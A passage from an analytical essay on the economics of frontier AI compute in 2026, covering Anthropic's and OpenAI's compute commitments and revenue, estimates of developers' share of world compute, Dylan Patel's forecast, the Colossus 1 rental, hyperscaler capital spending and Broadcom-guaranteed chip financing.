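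Anthropic's payments rise after the first year. It owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months from October 2026, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue, and more than $450 billion in total by the end of 2030. Payments after the first twelve months average about $117 billion a year. To keep compute spending at the third quarter's 58 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year in that period, three times its current level.

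### Why being wrong by a year could be fatal

Dario Amodei said on a podcast in early 2026 that developers must buy computing capacity years ahead. He said a developer could therefore go bankrupt if it misjudged the timing of its growth by a year, or if its revenue grew fivefold a year when it had planned for tenfold.

Suppose a developer has revenue of $1 billion and spends half its revenue on compute, which it must order two years in advance. If it expects revenue to grow tenfold a year, it plans for $100 billion in the second year and orders $50 billion of compute. If it expects fivefold growth, it plans for $25 billion and orders $12.5 billion. The last two columns show the revenue left after that year's compute bill, before salaries and other expenses.

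| Actual growth | Demand in year two | Ordered for tenfold growth | Ordered for fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | +$50 billion | +$12.5 billion, with $75 billion of demand unmet |
| Fivefold a year | $25 billion | –$25 billion | +$12.5 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $10 billion | –$40 billion | –$2.5 billion |

Even if demand grows fivefold, the developer that planned for tenfold growth makes a loss equal to its revenue. The cautious developer stays solvent, but if demand does grow tenfold, it gives up three-quarters of its possible sales, and a bolder rival can take those customers.

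The margin for error shrinks as orders have to go in earlier. If a developer expects its revenue to multiply by *G* each year, spends a fraction *f* of that expected revenue on compute and orders *n* years ahead, it covers the compute bill only if actual growth is at least:

> *g* = *G* × *f*<sup>1/*n*</sup>

With *G* at 10 and *f* at one half, the developer needs annual growth of fivefold if it orders one year ahead, 7.1-fold if it orders two years ahead and 7.9-fold if it orders three years ahead. Second and Ho argued that longer lead times slow investment because investors wait for results. Amodei's argument adds a second reason, that an equally confident developer has to order less when it orders earlier.

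In the bottom row, the bold developer's revenue may still reach $100 billion a year later, which would comfortably pay for the compute. To survive until then, the developer needs someone to lend or invest $40 billion just after it has missed its forecast by 90%.

Anthropic's growth has already varied across the range that Amodei described. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* reported that revenue rose 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. If continued for a year, the first rate would multiply revenue by 35 and the second by 4.6, slightly below the fivefold case in his warning. One quarter is a weak basis for a forecast, though, and a shortage of compute may have held sales back.

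The company has ordered more cautiously than the developer in the example. If revenue stopped growing, next year's commitments would take all of it, but the company's cash would cover its other costs for some time. If revenue grew 24% a quarter, about half the latest rate, the commitments would take the same share of revenue as compute did in the third quarter. The larger risk comes after 2027, when the payments grow and today's cash may be gone.

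### What the listing raised

Anthropic went public at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. According to Gulf News' *AI giant Anthropic achieves historic $1.75 trillion valuation on first trading day*, the sale of 980 million shares raised a record $81.3 billion, which would rise to about $93.5 billion if the banks running the sale take up their option on more shares. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, even though the wider market fell more than 2%.

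Anthropic received only part of that money. WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* reported that the company sold about 956 million of the shares itself; existing shareholders sold the rest. At $83 each, Anthropic's shares raised $79.4 billion before fees, enough to pay its compute commitments for next year and a couple of months beyond. Added to the $131.9 billion it held at the end of September, that makes about $211 billion.

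So even the largest share sale in history covers less than half of the payments due by 2030. Its main benefit, in the worked example's terms, is that Anthropic can now survive a forecast that is wrong by a year, if the error comes soon and is not much more than a year. Borrowing may be a less attractive way to get through a second bad year, because the investment firm Blackstone expects rating agencies to rate Anthropic's debt just below investment grade, which would raise its interest costs.

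### OpenAI's smaller revenue and larger bill

OpenAI reportedly had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter, some 60% of Anthropic's. At that rate it would take in about $40 billion a year, less than the $50 billion it planned to spend on compute in 2026. It also reportedly expected to spend about $45 billion more than it took in, so it depends far more on outside money than Anthropic does.

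These figures conflict with a late-September Axios report, which cited unnamed sources and put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. If that figure was September's revenue multiplied by twelve, OpenAI took in about $5.8 billion that month. That would leave only $4.2 billion of the quarter's $10 billion for July and August together, a run rate of about $25 billion. But The Business Times had reported a run rate of over $40 billion in mid-August.

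At least one of the three numbers must therefore be wrong or measure something else. A recurring-revenue figure might include contracts whose payments haven't begun, or sales before partners take their share. Until OpenAI publishes accounts, $40 billion is the safer estimate of its annualised revenue, because a company has less room to choose a favourable definition when it reports three months of revenue than when it multiplies one month by twelve.

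Raising money had also become harder. Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but the round proved difficult. Even if the round succeeds, $30 billion would cover only two-thirds of the expected cash burn. OpenAI's plans for compute through 2030 therefore depend on investors continuing to provide money well before customers do.

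That makes OpenAI the better test of the finance view. Anthropic had plenty of money and too few chips in 2026, so its experience can't show what happens when money runs short. If OpenAI fails to raise enough and has to give up compute while chips are still available, its finances will have been the binding constraint.

### Has revenue met Nesov's condition?

Nesov expected compute growth to slow if the leading AI companies' revenue levelled off near $100 billion a year, which would be enough to fund his $140 billion training system of 2028 but not the $770 billion one of 2030. No standalone developer earns $100 billion a year yet. Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, and one more quarter of 47% growth would raise that to almost exactly $100 billion. Its twelve-month revenue would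 then pass $100 billion around the middle of 2027. Even at 10% growth a quarter, it would do so in early 2028. OpenAI's revenue is running at $40 billion a year and would have to grow to two and a half times that to reach $100 billion.

Annual revenue of $100 billion would make Nesov's 2028 system affordable, but wouldn't prevent the slowdown he expected afterwards. If revenue has to rise in proportion to the cost of the system, a $770 billion system would require about $550 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow 26% every quarter to reach that rate by the end of 2028, or 17% to reach it by the end of 2029. Both are well below its latest growth rate, but the company would have to sustain such growth for years, and it has warned investors that growth is likely to slow, possibly sharply.

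Anthropic could also lose some of its existing revenue. About 80% of revenue comes from usage-based sales, so customers can cut back quickly while Anthropic's compute contracts continue. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company estimated that 5 to 7% of the year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies.

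The accounts do cast doubt on one of Nesov's assumptions, that developers must become large businesses before they can make commitments on this scale. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything. Anthropic signed them when its annualized revenue was less than half that amount. Suppliers and investors have in effect paid in advance for success the company hasn't yet had. This could postpone the slowdown, or make it more abrupt if the revenue doesn't arrive.

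### Did the richer developer have the better models?

Finances did not decide which company led in 2026. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion renting compute in 2025, while Anthropic's compute bill was $7.3 billion, yet which of them was ahead the next year depended on the test. Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index, rated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 level in early September 2026, and by the end of the month it had Claude Opus 5.5 in front. OpenAI led on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system learns unfamiliar interactive puzzles, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and the slightly older Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

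The relation between compute and test scores would roughly predict a close contest. OpenAI spent about 2.2 times as much as Anthropic. By Mertens and colleagues' estimate, 2.2 times the training compute raises a score of 50% to about 57%. Better data or training methods could easily outweigh that advantage, and OpenAI may have used a different share of its compute for training than Anthropic did.

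Revenue may also be mainly a result of good models rather than a cause of them. Anthropic's focus on programming brought in business customers, and its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 while it spent less than half as much on compute as OpenAI. Its financial lead in the third quarter of 2026 came after it already had models that customers wanted. Most of the extra compute that this money pays for has not yet arrived, so its effect on capability should start to appear in the models of 2027 and 2028.

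## 2026: the frontier developers' share of the world's compute

Anthropic and OpenAI can buy more compute only if someone makes new chips or gives up existing ones. How long their compute can grow faster than the world's supply depends on the share they already use, which neither company publishes. On 20 May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30%. The top five, which also include the AI labs inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half.

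### From electricity to a share of the world

OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To turn power into compute, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI rented Nvidia's chips in the proportions in which Nvidia sold them. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts once its share of the server and network is included, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200 chip draws about 2,090 watts but has 2.5 times the peak speed, so a megawatt of GB200s is worth about 1,210 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's mix lay between the two:

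> 1,950 megawatts × 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt ≈ 1.74 million

Epoch AI added the extra 50 megawatts because it thinks the disclosed figure is more likely to be too low than too high. It sees a 10% chance that OpenAI was counting the power of whole buildings, including cooling, in which case the result could be up to 30% smaller.

The world total is estimated from chip sales, which are mostly calculated from the revenue of Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD. Chips aren't in use as soon as they are sold. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it took only weeks. But a chipmaker may book the sale when the chip goes to a server assembler, well before a cloud company receives it. Because the stock triples every year, the estimate of working compute falls from 16 million H100-equivalents with a one-quarter delay to 12 million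 with a two-quarter delay.

> 1.74 ÷ 16 = 11%
>
> 1.74 ÷ 12 = 14.5%

The range of 10 to 15% reflects uncertainty about installation times but not about OpenAI itself. With both included, OpenAI's share could be between 8 and 18%.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because it comes from a competitor. Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* described a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic ended 2025 with 1.4 gigawatts of power. About half of that probably ran Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, which do less work per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell. This gives Anthropic about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's two large Trainium sites in Indiana and Mississippi account for 500,000 to 700,000 of them, so the total is at least plausible. But Anthropic supposedly had three-quarters as much power as OpenAI, while its 2025 compute bill was less than half as large. Cheaper chips or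 a late surge in capacity might explain the difference.

Estimating xAI's compute takes less guesswork, because most of it was in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, and xAI's parent company, SpaceX, has disclosed how many chips they hold.

Epoch AI published fuller estimates in September. The table compares them with Epoch's estimates for a year earlier and with a working figure of 16 million for the world stock.

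| Developer | End of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | End of 2025, with 90% interval | Growth in 2025 | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 4.5× | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 3.8× | 10% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 5.7× | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 4.0× | 6% |
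| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 203,000 | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 3.0× | 4% |
| All five | 1.46 million | 6.13 million | 4.2× | 38% |

The September figures are consistent with the May conclusions. The first three companies have 22 to 30% of the world's compute, depending on the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic alone have 18 to 24%, a little above the 15 to 20% in the May article. OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in a year while the world's tripled, so its share grew 1.5-fold, the rate Dean had assumed.

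A longer delay would also mean that fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips were working. Adjusting for that, I get about 5.6 million for the five developers, or 47% of the 12 million. Without the adjustment, they would have 6.13 million, or just over half.

### How much do Google and Meta use for frontier AI?

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, and roughly 3.4 million were working. Its chief financial officer has said that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outsiders (Anthropic among them) and also runs Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research take 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other:

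> (0.5 × 35%) + (0.5 × 57%) = 46%
>
> 46% of 3.4 million ≈ 1.6 million

Only the even split comes from Google. One clue to the rest is a line in its parent Alphabet's accounts that covers mainly shared AI research and came to $16.8 billion in 2025. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development that year. Google's own chips probably cost it less than half what OpenAI pays for the same computing speed, so Alphabet's figure is consistent with about a million H100-equivalents for DeepMind's research alone. But Google also uses AI chips for many things unrelated to DeepMind, including advertising, translation and self-driving cars. DeepMind's true fraction could be a third or two-thirds.

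Meta's frontier AI share is harder still to estimate. The company owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, but it also needs compute for the large AI models that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram, which support a business with more than $200 billion a year in revenue. In early 2025 Meta said that most of its capital spending would go to this core business. Later that year it hired aggressively for its new laboratory and promised it "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI estimates that the laboratory gets between 33% and 80% of Meta's compute, with a median of about half, and admits that the number is "vibe-sy".

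The top five would use 32% of the world's compute if both laboratories were at the bottom of their intervals, and 48% if both were at the top. Their share therefore seems likely to be under half, though it would exceed half if both laboratories were at the top and installation also took two quarters.

### The unit can hide a larger lead

H100-equivalents leave out the memory and the links between chips, which matter for serving AI agents. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li used an index designed to measure the capacity to serve agents. By this index, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its peak computing speed grew only 2.6-fold.

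The index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each has a long text already in memory and adds about a thousand new tokens. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), one GB300 chip equals eight H200s on this measure, and the Blackwell generation supplies 73% of the world's serving capacity but 50% of its peak speed. The index describes hardware potential, but in a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output.

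Nobody has published the developers' shares in this unit. OpenAI's chips were mostly Blackwell by the end of 2025, so its share of serving capacity was probably above 11%. Anthropic's may have been below 7%, because the company relied heavily on Trainium 2.

### How long the headroom lasts

A developer's share changes by the ratio of two growth rates:

> share after *t* years = starting share × (developer's growth ÷ world's growth)<sup>*t*</sup>

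In Epoch AI's example, two leading developers start with a combined 20% of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, so their share grows by a factor of 4/3 each year. It doubles in 2.4 years, which Epoch AI rounds to two and a half, and reaches 84% after five. During the sixth year, they would need more compute than exists.

The example is sensitive to how fast the world's compute grows, and there are now several estimates of that rate. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson measured growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. Li's figure for the latest year is 2.6-fold.

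| World's growth per year (leaders at 4×) | Years from 20% to 40% | Years from 20% to 80% | Date of 80%, counting from end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× (average since 2022) | 3.6 | 7.2 | early 2033 |
| 3× (the May example) | 2.4 | 4.8 | late 2030 |
| 2.6× (year to mid-2026) | 1.6 | 3.2 | early 2029 |

The last row is the most recent, and a stock's growth rate drifts towards that of the additions to it, which has been about 2.5-fold a year. Both points favour 2.6, but I would not bet on it over 3, because supply may be speeding up again. In May, Epoch AI expected the hyperscalers' capital spending to rise about 70% in 2026, whereas Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* puts third-quarter spending by five of them 118% above a year earlier. Higher memory prices will have absorbed some of that money. Epoch AI also found that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled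 in a single quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI has made no formal forecast for the end of 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic both quadruple their compute in 2026 and the world's total compute grows 2.6- to 3-fold, their combined share will be 24 to 28% at the end of the year.

Two further adjustments bring the date forward. The first is that not all of the remaining compute is for sale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China, where American developers are unlikely to rent much of it. Meta also won't readily give up the chips it uses to sell advertising. If the two leaders can reach 60% at most, they run out of room to gain share in the May example after 3.8 years, in late 2029 instead of late 2030.

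The other adjustment is to count all five developers. Their combined compute grew 4.2-fold in 2025, and they start from 38% of the world's compute. At the same rates, they would use 80% by early 2028. This calculation is more relevant to the pace of the frontier as a whole, because the leaders can't take compute from DeepMind without slowing another frontier developer. It is also less reliable, because the 2024 figures for Google and Meta are close to guesswork.

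### What happens when it runs out

From then on, developers' compute grows only as fast as the world's. To keep the world's stock quadrupling every year, manufacturers would have to deliver about four times as much new compute each year as the year before. Chips get about 1.3 times better per dollar each year, so spending would have to roughly triple annually (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1). Epoch AI makes the weaker claim that spending would have to more than double. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, tripling would bring spending to $3.1 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029, the latter being about 8 or 9% of current world GDP.

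If spending can't triple, compute growth has to slow but doesn't stop. Suppose last year's purchases tripled the stock of compute from 1 to 3, and buyers then spend the same sum every year on chips that keep improving 1.3-fold.

| Year | New compute | Stock at end of year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year of rising spending | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0× |
| First flat year | 2.6 | 5.6 | 1.9× |
| Second | 3.4 | 9.0 | 1.6× |
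| Third | 4.4 | 13.4 | 1.5× |

Growth approaches 1.3-fold only after many years, because each year's purchases add to the old chips. Even if buyers halved their spending, the stock would still grow 1.4-fold in the first year. The table ignores retired chips, but this makes little difference so soon after a boom. If chips last five years, retirements would remove under 3% of the stock by the end of the third flat year, since nearly all of it would be less than five years old.

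This softens Nesov's forecast without contradicting it. His growth rate drops to 1.4 as soon as spending levels off because he was describing one training system, which a developer replaces with a better one for the same price. A developer's total compute accumulates, so its growth would take about four years of flat spending to slow to that rate. The developer could also make its largest runs bigger by using more of the compute it already has. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, an August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated that the main training phase of Anthropic's Mythos took less than 200 megawatts for about two months, at a company with gigawatts available. He added that coordinating many sites for one run is difficult, so a developer couldn't use all of its spare compute at once.

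The slowdown would still be large. Under the rule that Whitfill and colleagues derived, capability would advance about 45% as fast in the first flat year as it did when developers' compute quadrupled annually, 34% as fast in the second and 29% in the third. The effect on finished models would come later, perhaps by years.

### Patel's forecast of two dominant companies

Epoch AI leaves open whether the leaders will use up the headroom or slow down first. Patel expects them to use it up. He said in the same interview that Anthropic and OpenAI will control "most of the usable flops in the world" towards the end of 2028 if the trend continues. His reason is that they can outbid everyone else. A megawatt of compute usually rents for $10 to $15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned up to $50 million from it.

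Summaries of the interview have repeated a calculation in which the leaders' compute triples every year and the world's doubles. The AI Corner calls this "Patel's math", but the host, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation to the guest), proposed those rates. He was also talking about each company growing from 2 gigawatts to 54 by the end of 2028, whereas its summary applies these figures to the two companies combined.

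At the host's rates, the leading developers' compute triples each year while the world's doubles, so their share grows 1.5-fold a year, or 3.4-fold over the three years to the end of 2028. To end with more than half of the world's compute, they must have started with at least 15%, and Epoch AI's estimates indicate that they did.

Dylan Patel instead expected the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and roughly 70 in 2028, with the two companies taking about 30%, 40 to 50% and 70 to 80% of those additions. Their share of the world total depends on how much compute already existed. Patel agreed when the host put that total at over 200 gigawatts by the end of 2028, which implies about 50 at the start of 2026. Epoch AI's 16 million working H100-equivalents would need only about 18 gigawatts if the rest of the world had chips like OpenAI's. Patel may have been counting older chips or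 the power of whole buildings. The table uses the midpoint of each of his ranges and starts the two companies at 3.3 gigawatts, the sum of OpenAI's two figures.

| End of | World adds (GW) | Two companies take | Two companies' total (GW) | Share if world began at 18 GW | Share if world began at 50 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | – | 3.3 | 18% | 7% |
| 2026 | 30 | 30% | 12 | 26% | 15% |
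| 2027 | 50 | 45% | 35 | 36% | 27% |
| 2028 | 70 | 75% | 87 | 52% | 44% |

Measured in gigawatts, a majority for the two companies is uncertain. But Patel's claim was about usable operations, and their share of those is higher because they take most of the newest chips, which do more operations per watt. If efficiency keeps improving as it did between the H100 and the GB200, and if that step took two years, their share of operations comes to 52 to 57%, so his figures narrowly support his claim.

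The two companies' final share depends almost entirely on how much of the new compute they take in 2028. If they take half instead of three-quarters, they end with 40 to 44% of the world's operations. Patel himself was unsure about that year, which he said "may be a little difficult" because Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell so much and the price would have to rise to between $25 million and $50 million per megawatt. At $25 million, the 52 gigawatts the two companies would add in 2028 would cost $1.3 trillion a year. Their combined revenue was running at $105 billion a year in August 2026, according to Epoch AI. Patel also thought safety rules could hold back the companies' best models and so reduce the revenue that lets them outbid others.

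The companies' known plans are more modest. In the April 2026 memo that Mint described, OpenAI expected to have a "low-double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027 and about 30 by 2030. It expected Anthropic to have 7 or 8 in 2027. If OpenAI has 12, the two would have about 20 gigawatts at the end of 2027, compared with 35 in Patel's figures. Their share of the world's compute would hardly have risen since 2025 if the world had 18 gigawatts then. OpenAI wanted investors to believe it was pulling ahead, so it had a reason to give a low figure for Anthropic. Both companies have also signed large contracts since the memo.

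Anthropic's contracts don't close the gap. At $10 to $15 million per megawatt, the $69.8 billion it owes in the year from October 2026 pays for an average of 5 to 7 gigawatts. Half of the two companies' total in the table would be 6 gigawatts at the start of 2027 and 17 at the end of the year. Anthropic has signed more contracts all year and can still sign others, but a majority of the world's compute by the end of 2028 requires purchases that nobody has announced. I think a share between a quarter and a half is more likely.

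### Colossus 1 changes hands

Patel's forecast also assumes that compute moves to whoever can earn the most from it. One large case is Colossus 1, which xAI built to train its own Grok models and which made up about 45% of xAI's compute at the end of 2025. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. That is $15 billion a year, about twice Anthropic's entire compute bill for 2025.

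The 280,000 H100-equivalents that Anthropic rented at Colossus 1 equaled almost a quarter of the compute it was using at the end of 2025. The rental used up some of Anthropic's headroom but didn't reduce the headroom of the top five developers as a group, because the chips went from one of them to another and their combined share stayed the same.

The chips kept their value when their first user needed them less. If half of Anthropic's payment was for Colossus 1, SpaceX received about $3 an hour for each H100-equivalent. A later contract gives a clearer price: from October 2026, Google was to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, presumably Blackwell. That is about $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for typical three-year contracts in August 2025. Anthropic later took much more of SpaceX's capacity, in a deal that runs into 2029, according to Hindustan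 Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*.

This looks like good evidence for the rival view that the total stock of compute matters more than any one developer's finances, because if one developer gets into financial trouble, another uses its chips.

I find it less convincing than it first appears, because xAI never ran out of money and had become part of SpaceX, which kept building. Even after giving up Colossus 1, SpaceX still had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for its own AI work in mid-2026, more than xAI's total six months earlier. The handover also happened during a shortage, when Anthropic had cash and too few chips. In a bust, several developers might try to rent out chips at once, with nobody in Anthropic's position to take them. Anthropic's right to leave at short notice also keeps most of the risk with SpaceX, which has already offered a discount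 on the H200s that Anthropic gave up.

A developer's failure would also affect chips that don't exist yet. Colossus 1 was already running when Anthropic rented it, but most data centres start with a contract, because an ordinary cloud company has to show lenders a customer's commitment before it can borrow the money to build. When the world's stock of compute triples in a year, two-thirds of the compute at the end of that year is new. Another company can use existing chips, but a cancelled order leaves no chips to take over. Patel estimated Anthropic and OpenAI's share of 2026 additions at about 30%. If their orders had disappeared and nobody had replaced them, a stock otherwise set to triple would have grown to 2.4 times its starting size.

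## Late 2026: whether the wider economy can pay for the growth

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips, so other companies have to pay for the data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft pay for them with profits from advertising, shopping and software, and increasingly with money from shareholders and lenders. Everyone involved expects AI's end users to repay that money. The rival view therefore concerns money as well as chips, because if the economy's profits, savings or demand for AI run short, compute growth slows for all developers at once, however well each is doing.

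### A trillion dollars a year

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, do most of the building. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put their combined capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 at more than $210 billion, 84% above a year earlier. The companies' forecasts for the whole year total $720–740 billion. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German guide for investors, lists four more big spenders: Oracle at $92.5 billion, SpaceX at $85.6 billion, CoreWeave at $38 billion and Nebius at $27 billion.

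Together the eight companies spend about $973 billion, or 0.8% of world output, assuming that output is roughly $120 trillion. The total is approximate because Oracle's figure runs to May 2027, Chinese companies are missing, and some of the spending has little to do with AI. For example, Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter. Still, the total is consistent with Epoch AI's remark in May that AI capex was approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI also said that building much faster would take "dramatic economic changes".

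The spending has outgrown the profits that fund it. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) put the third-quarter net profit of seven large technology companies, including Apple and Broadcom, at $142 billion. The four hyperscalers alone spent almost one and a half times that on capex. Profits can still reach records because accountants spread the cost of a server over its useful life, which Google sets at six years. A company that buys $60 billion of servers spends the cash at once, but the purchase reduces its profit by only $10 billion a year for six years.

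Free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, shows the strain sooner. According to the Financial Times, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion, so the four companies together spent about $27 billion more than they took in that quarter. Their combined free cash flow over the twelve months to September was still positive, at $62 billion, but down from $209 billion a year before.

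AI may also be weakening one of the businesses that pay for it. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that Google's search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Google's managers conceded that AI answers don't yet bring in as much advertising as ordinary search links.

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Google expects a significant increase, but the companies have not given figures. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in total. Bank of America's estimate for the hyperscalers goes up to $1,163 billion, with free cash flow of about minus $163 billion. Those two figures imply that operations will bring in about $1 trillion in cash, and anything the companies spend beyond that has to come from outside funding.

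Spending $1 trillion in 2027 would be only a small step up from the four companies' planned pace at the end of 2026. They planned to spend $232 billion in the last quarter, which is $928 billion a year, so $1 trillion would be only 8% more. Even Bank of America's figure is only 25% above that annual rate.

Combining these budgets with the 1.3- to 1.49-fold annual improvement in chips per dollar gives the growth in new compute from 2026 to 2027:

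> low: $1,000 billion ÷ $730 billion × 1.3 ≈ 1.8
>
> high: $1,163 billion ÷ $730 billion × 1.49 ≈ 2.4

Sales of new compute have lately grown 2.5-fold a year, so both results imply a slowdown. If other buyers increase their spending at the same rate, the world's stock of compute would grow 2.1- to 2.6-fold in 2027, after growing 2.6- to 3-fold in 2026. More expensive memory would lower those figures. The economy can evidently pay for another doubling of the stock, but these budgets would not be enough to keep tripling it each year.

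A shortage of money doesn't explain every revision, though. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, and its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply.

### What AI's users pay

If you add up the revenue that companies attribute to AI, you count some dollars twice. Suppose a bank pays $100 for Claude through its Amazon account. Anthropic books $100 of revenue, pays Amazon a $15 fee and spends another $40 renting Amazon's chips. Amazon books that $55 as revenue too. Together the two companies report $155, although the bank paid only $100.

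Investment can raise the total without any customers. If Amazon invests $1 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's chips, Amazon's revenue rises by $1 billion.

A cautious count therefore starts with what customers pay the developers. Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter, and OpenAI reportedly had about $10 billion. Their combined revenue of about $27 billion was 13% of the four hyperscalers' capex that quarter. Not all of this revenue comes from final users, because the cloud companies are among Anthropic's customers and some startups pay for AI with their investors' money.

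The count leaves out a good deal too, including Google's sales of its own models and the AI work that other businesses run on rented chips. A generous upper limit would include the entire cloud business. Amazon's cloud took in $46 billion in the quarter, Microsoft's Azure $33 billion and Google Cloud $31 billion, for a total of $110 billion. Adding the developers' $27 billion gives $137 billion. From that one has to subtract whatever OpenAI and Anthropic paid these three clouds, which could be anything up to their whole compute bill of roughly $22 billion. The result is between $115 billion and $137 billion, or about 55 to 65% of the capex, and much of it is for ordinary storage and computing. (Neither count includes the extra advertising that Meta sells because AI chooses posts better. Nobody outside Meta can separate that.)

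Comparing one year's revenue with one year's building is harsh, since the buildings and chips will earn money for years. Google says that servers and networking make up about 65% of its technical investment and that its data centres last seven to 40 years. Applying the same split to the $973 billion, with 20 years for the buildings, gives the yearly cost of wear:

> $632 billion ÷ 6 + $341 billion ÷ 20 ≈ $122 billion a year

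This is the cost of 2026's purchases alone, before electricity, staff, interest or profit. A second year of equal purchases would double it. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter pace, so even on this more lenient measure, final users don't yet pay for the build-out. But another year or two of fast growth could close the shortfall. Investors are counting on that growth and committing more money each year.

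### Borrowing against chips

Until recently the largest technology companies paid for data centres with their own cash. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds. LaC News24 reported that Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027.

Anthropic can't borrow on the same terms, because it has a much shorter record of making money. In June 2026 Broadcom therefore set up a financing platform with two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone. According to Apollo (2026), the first deal raised $35 billion for more than a gigawatt of Anthropic's capacity. A second, for $63 billion, followed in late October. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) describes its structure, which works in four steps:

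1. The partners create a new company whose only business is this deal. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley arrange about $43.5 billion of senior loans for it, and Blackstone commits to the junior financing, which lenders get back only after the senior loans are repaid.
2. The new company uses the money to buy AI chips and networking equipment from Broadcom.
3. It leases the equipment to Anthropic, starting in 2027, and repays its lenders out of the rent.
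4. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment turns out to be worth less than the senior loans, Broadcom makes up the difference.

Suppose Anthropic stops paying when the new company still owes $30 billion on the senior loans, and the used chips sell for $18 billion. Broadcom pays the remaining $12 billion, so the senior lenders lose nothing, but Blackstone gets nothing back on its junior loan. The senior lenders are therefore relying mostly on Broadcom's credit, while Anthropic gets the chips without having to borrow or pay the full price upfront.

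Broadcom sells more chips this way, but it keeps much of the risk that a chipmaker normally sheds with a sale. It has guaranteed up to $29 billion on the first deal and about $43.5 billion on the second. Apollo announced plans for more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028, for OpenAI as well as Anthropic. At the first deal's price, 20 gigawatts would cost up to $700 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same fraction as in the two existing deals, it would be liable for roughly $500 billion. The rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that the risk would grow if it made several such deals in a short time.

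The guarantee is also most likely to cost Broadcom money when Broadcom can least afford it. If demand for AI falls so far that Anthropic can't pay its rent, other companies will want fewer chips too, and used chips will sell for little.

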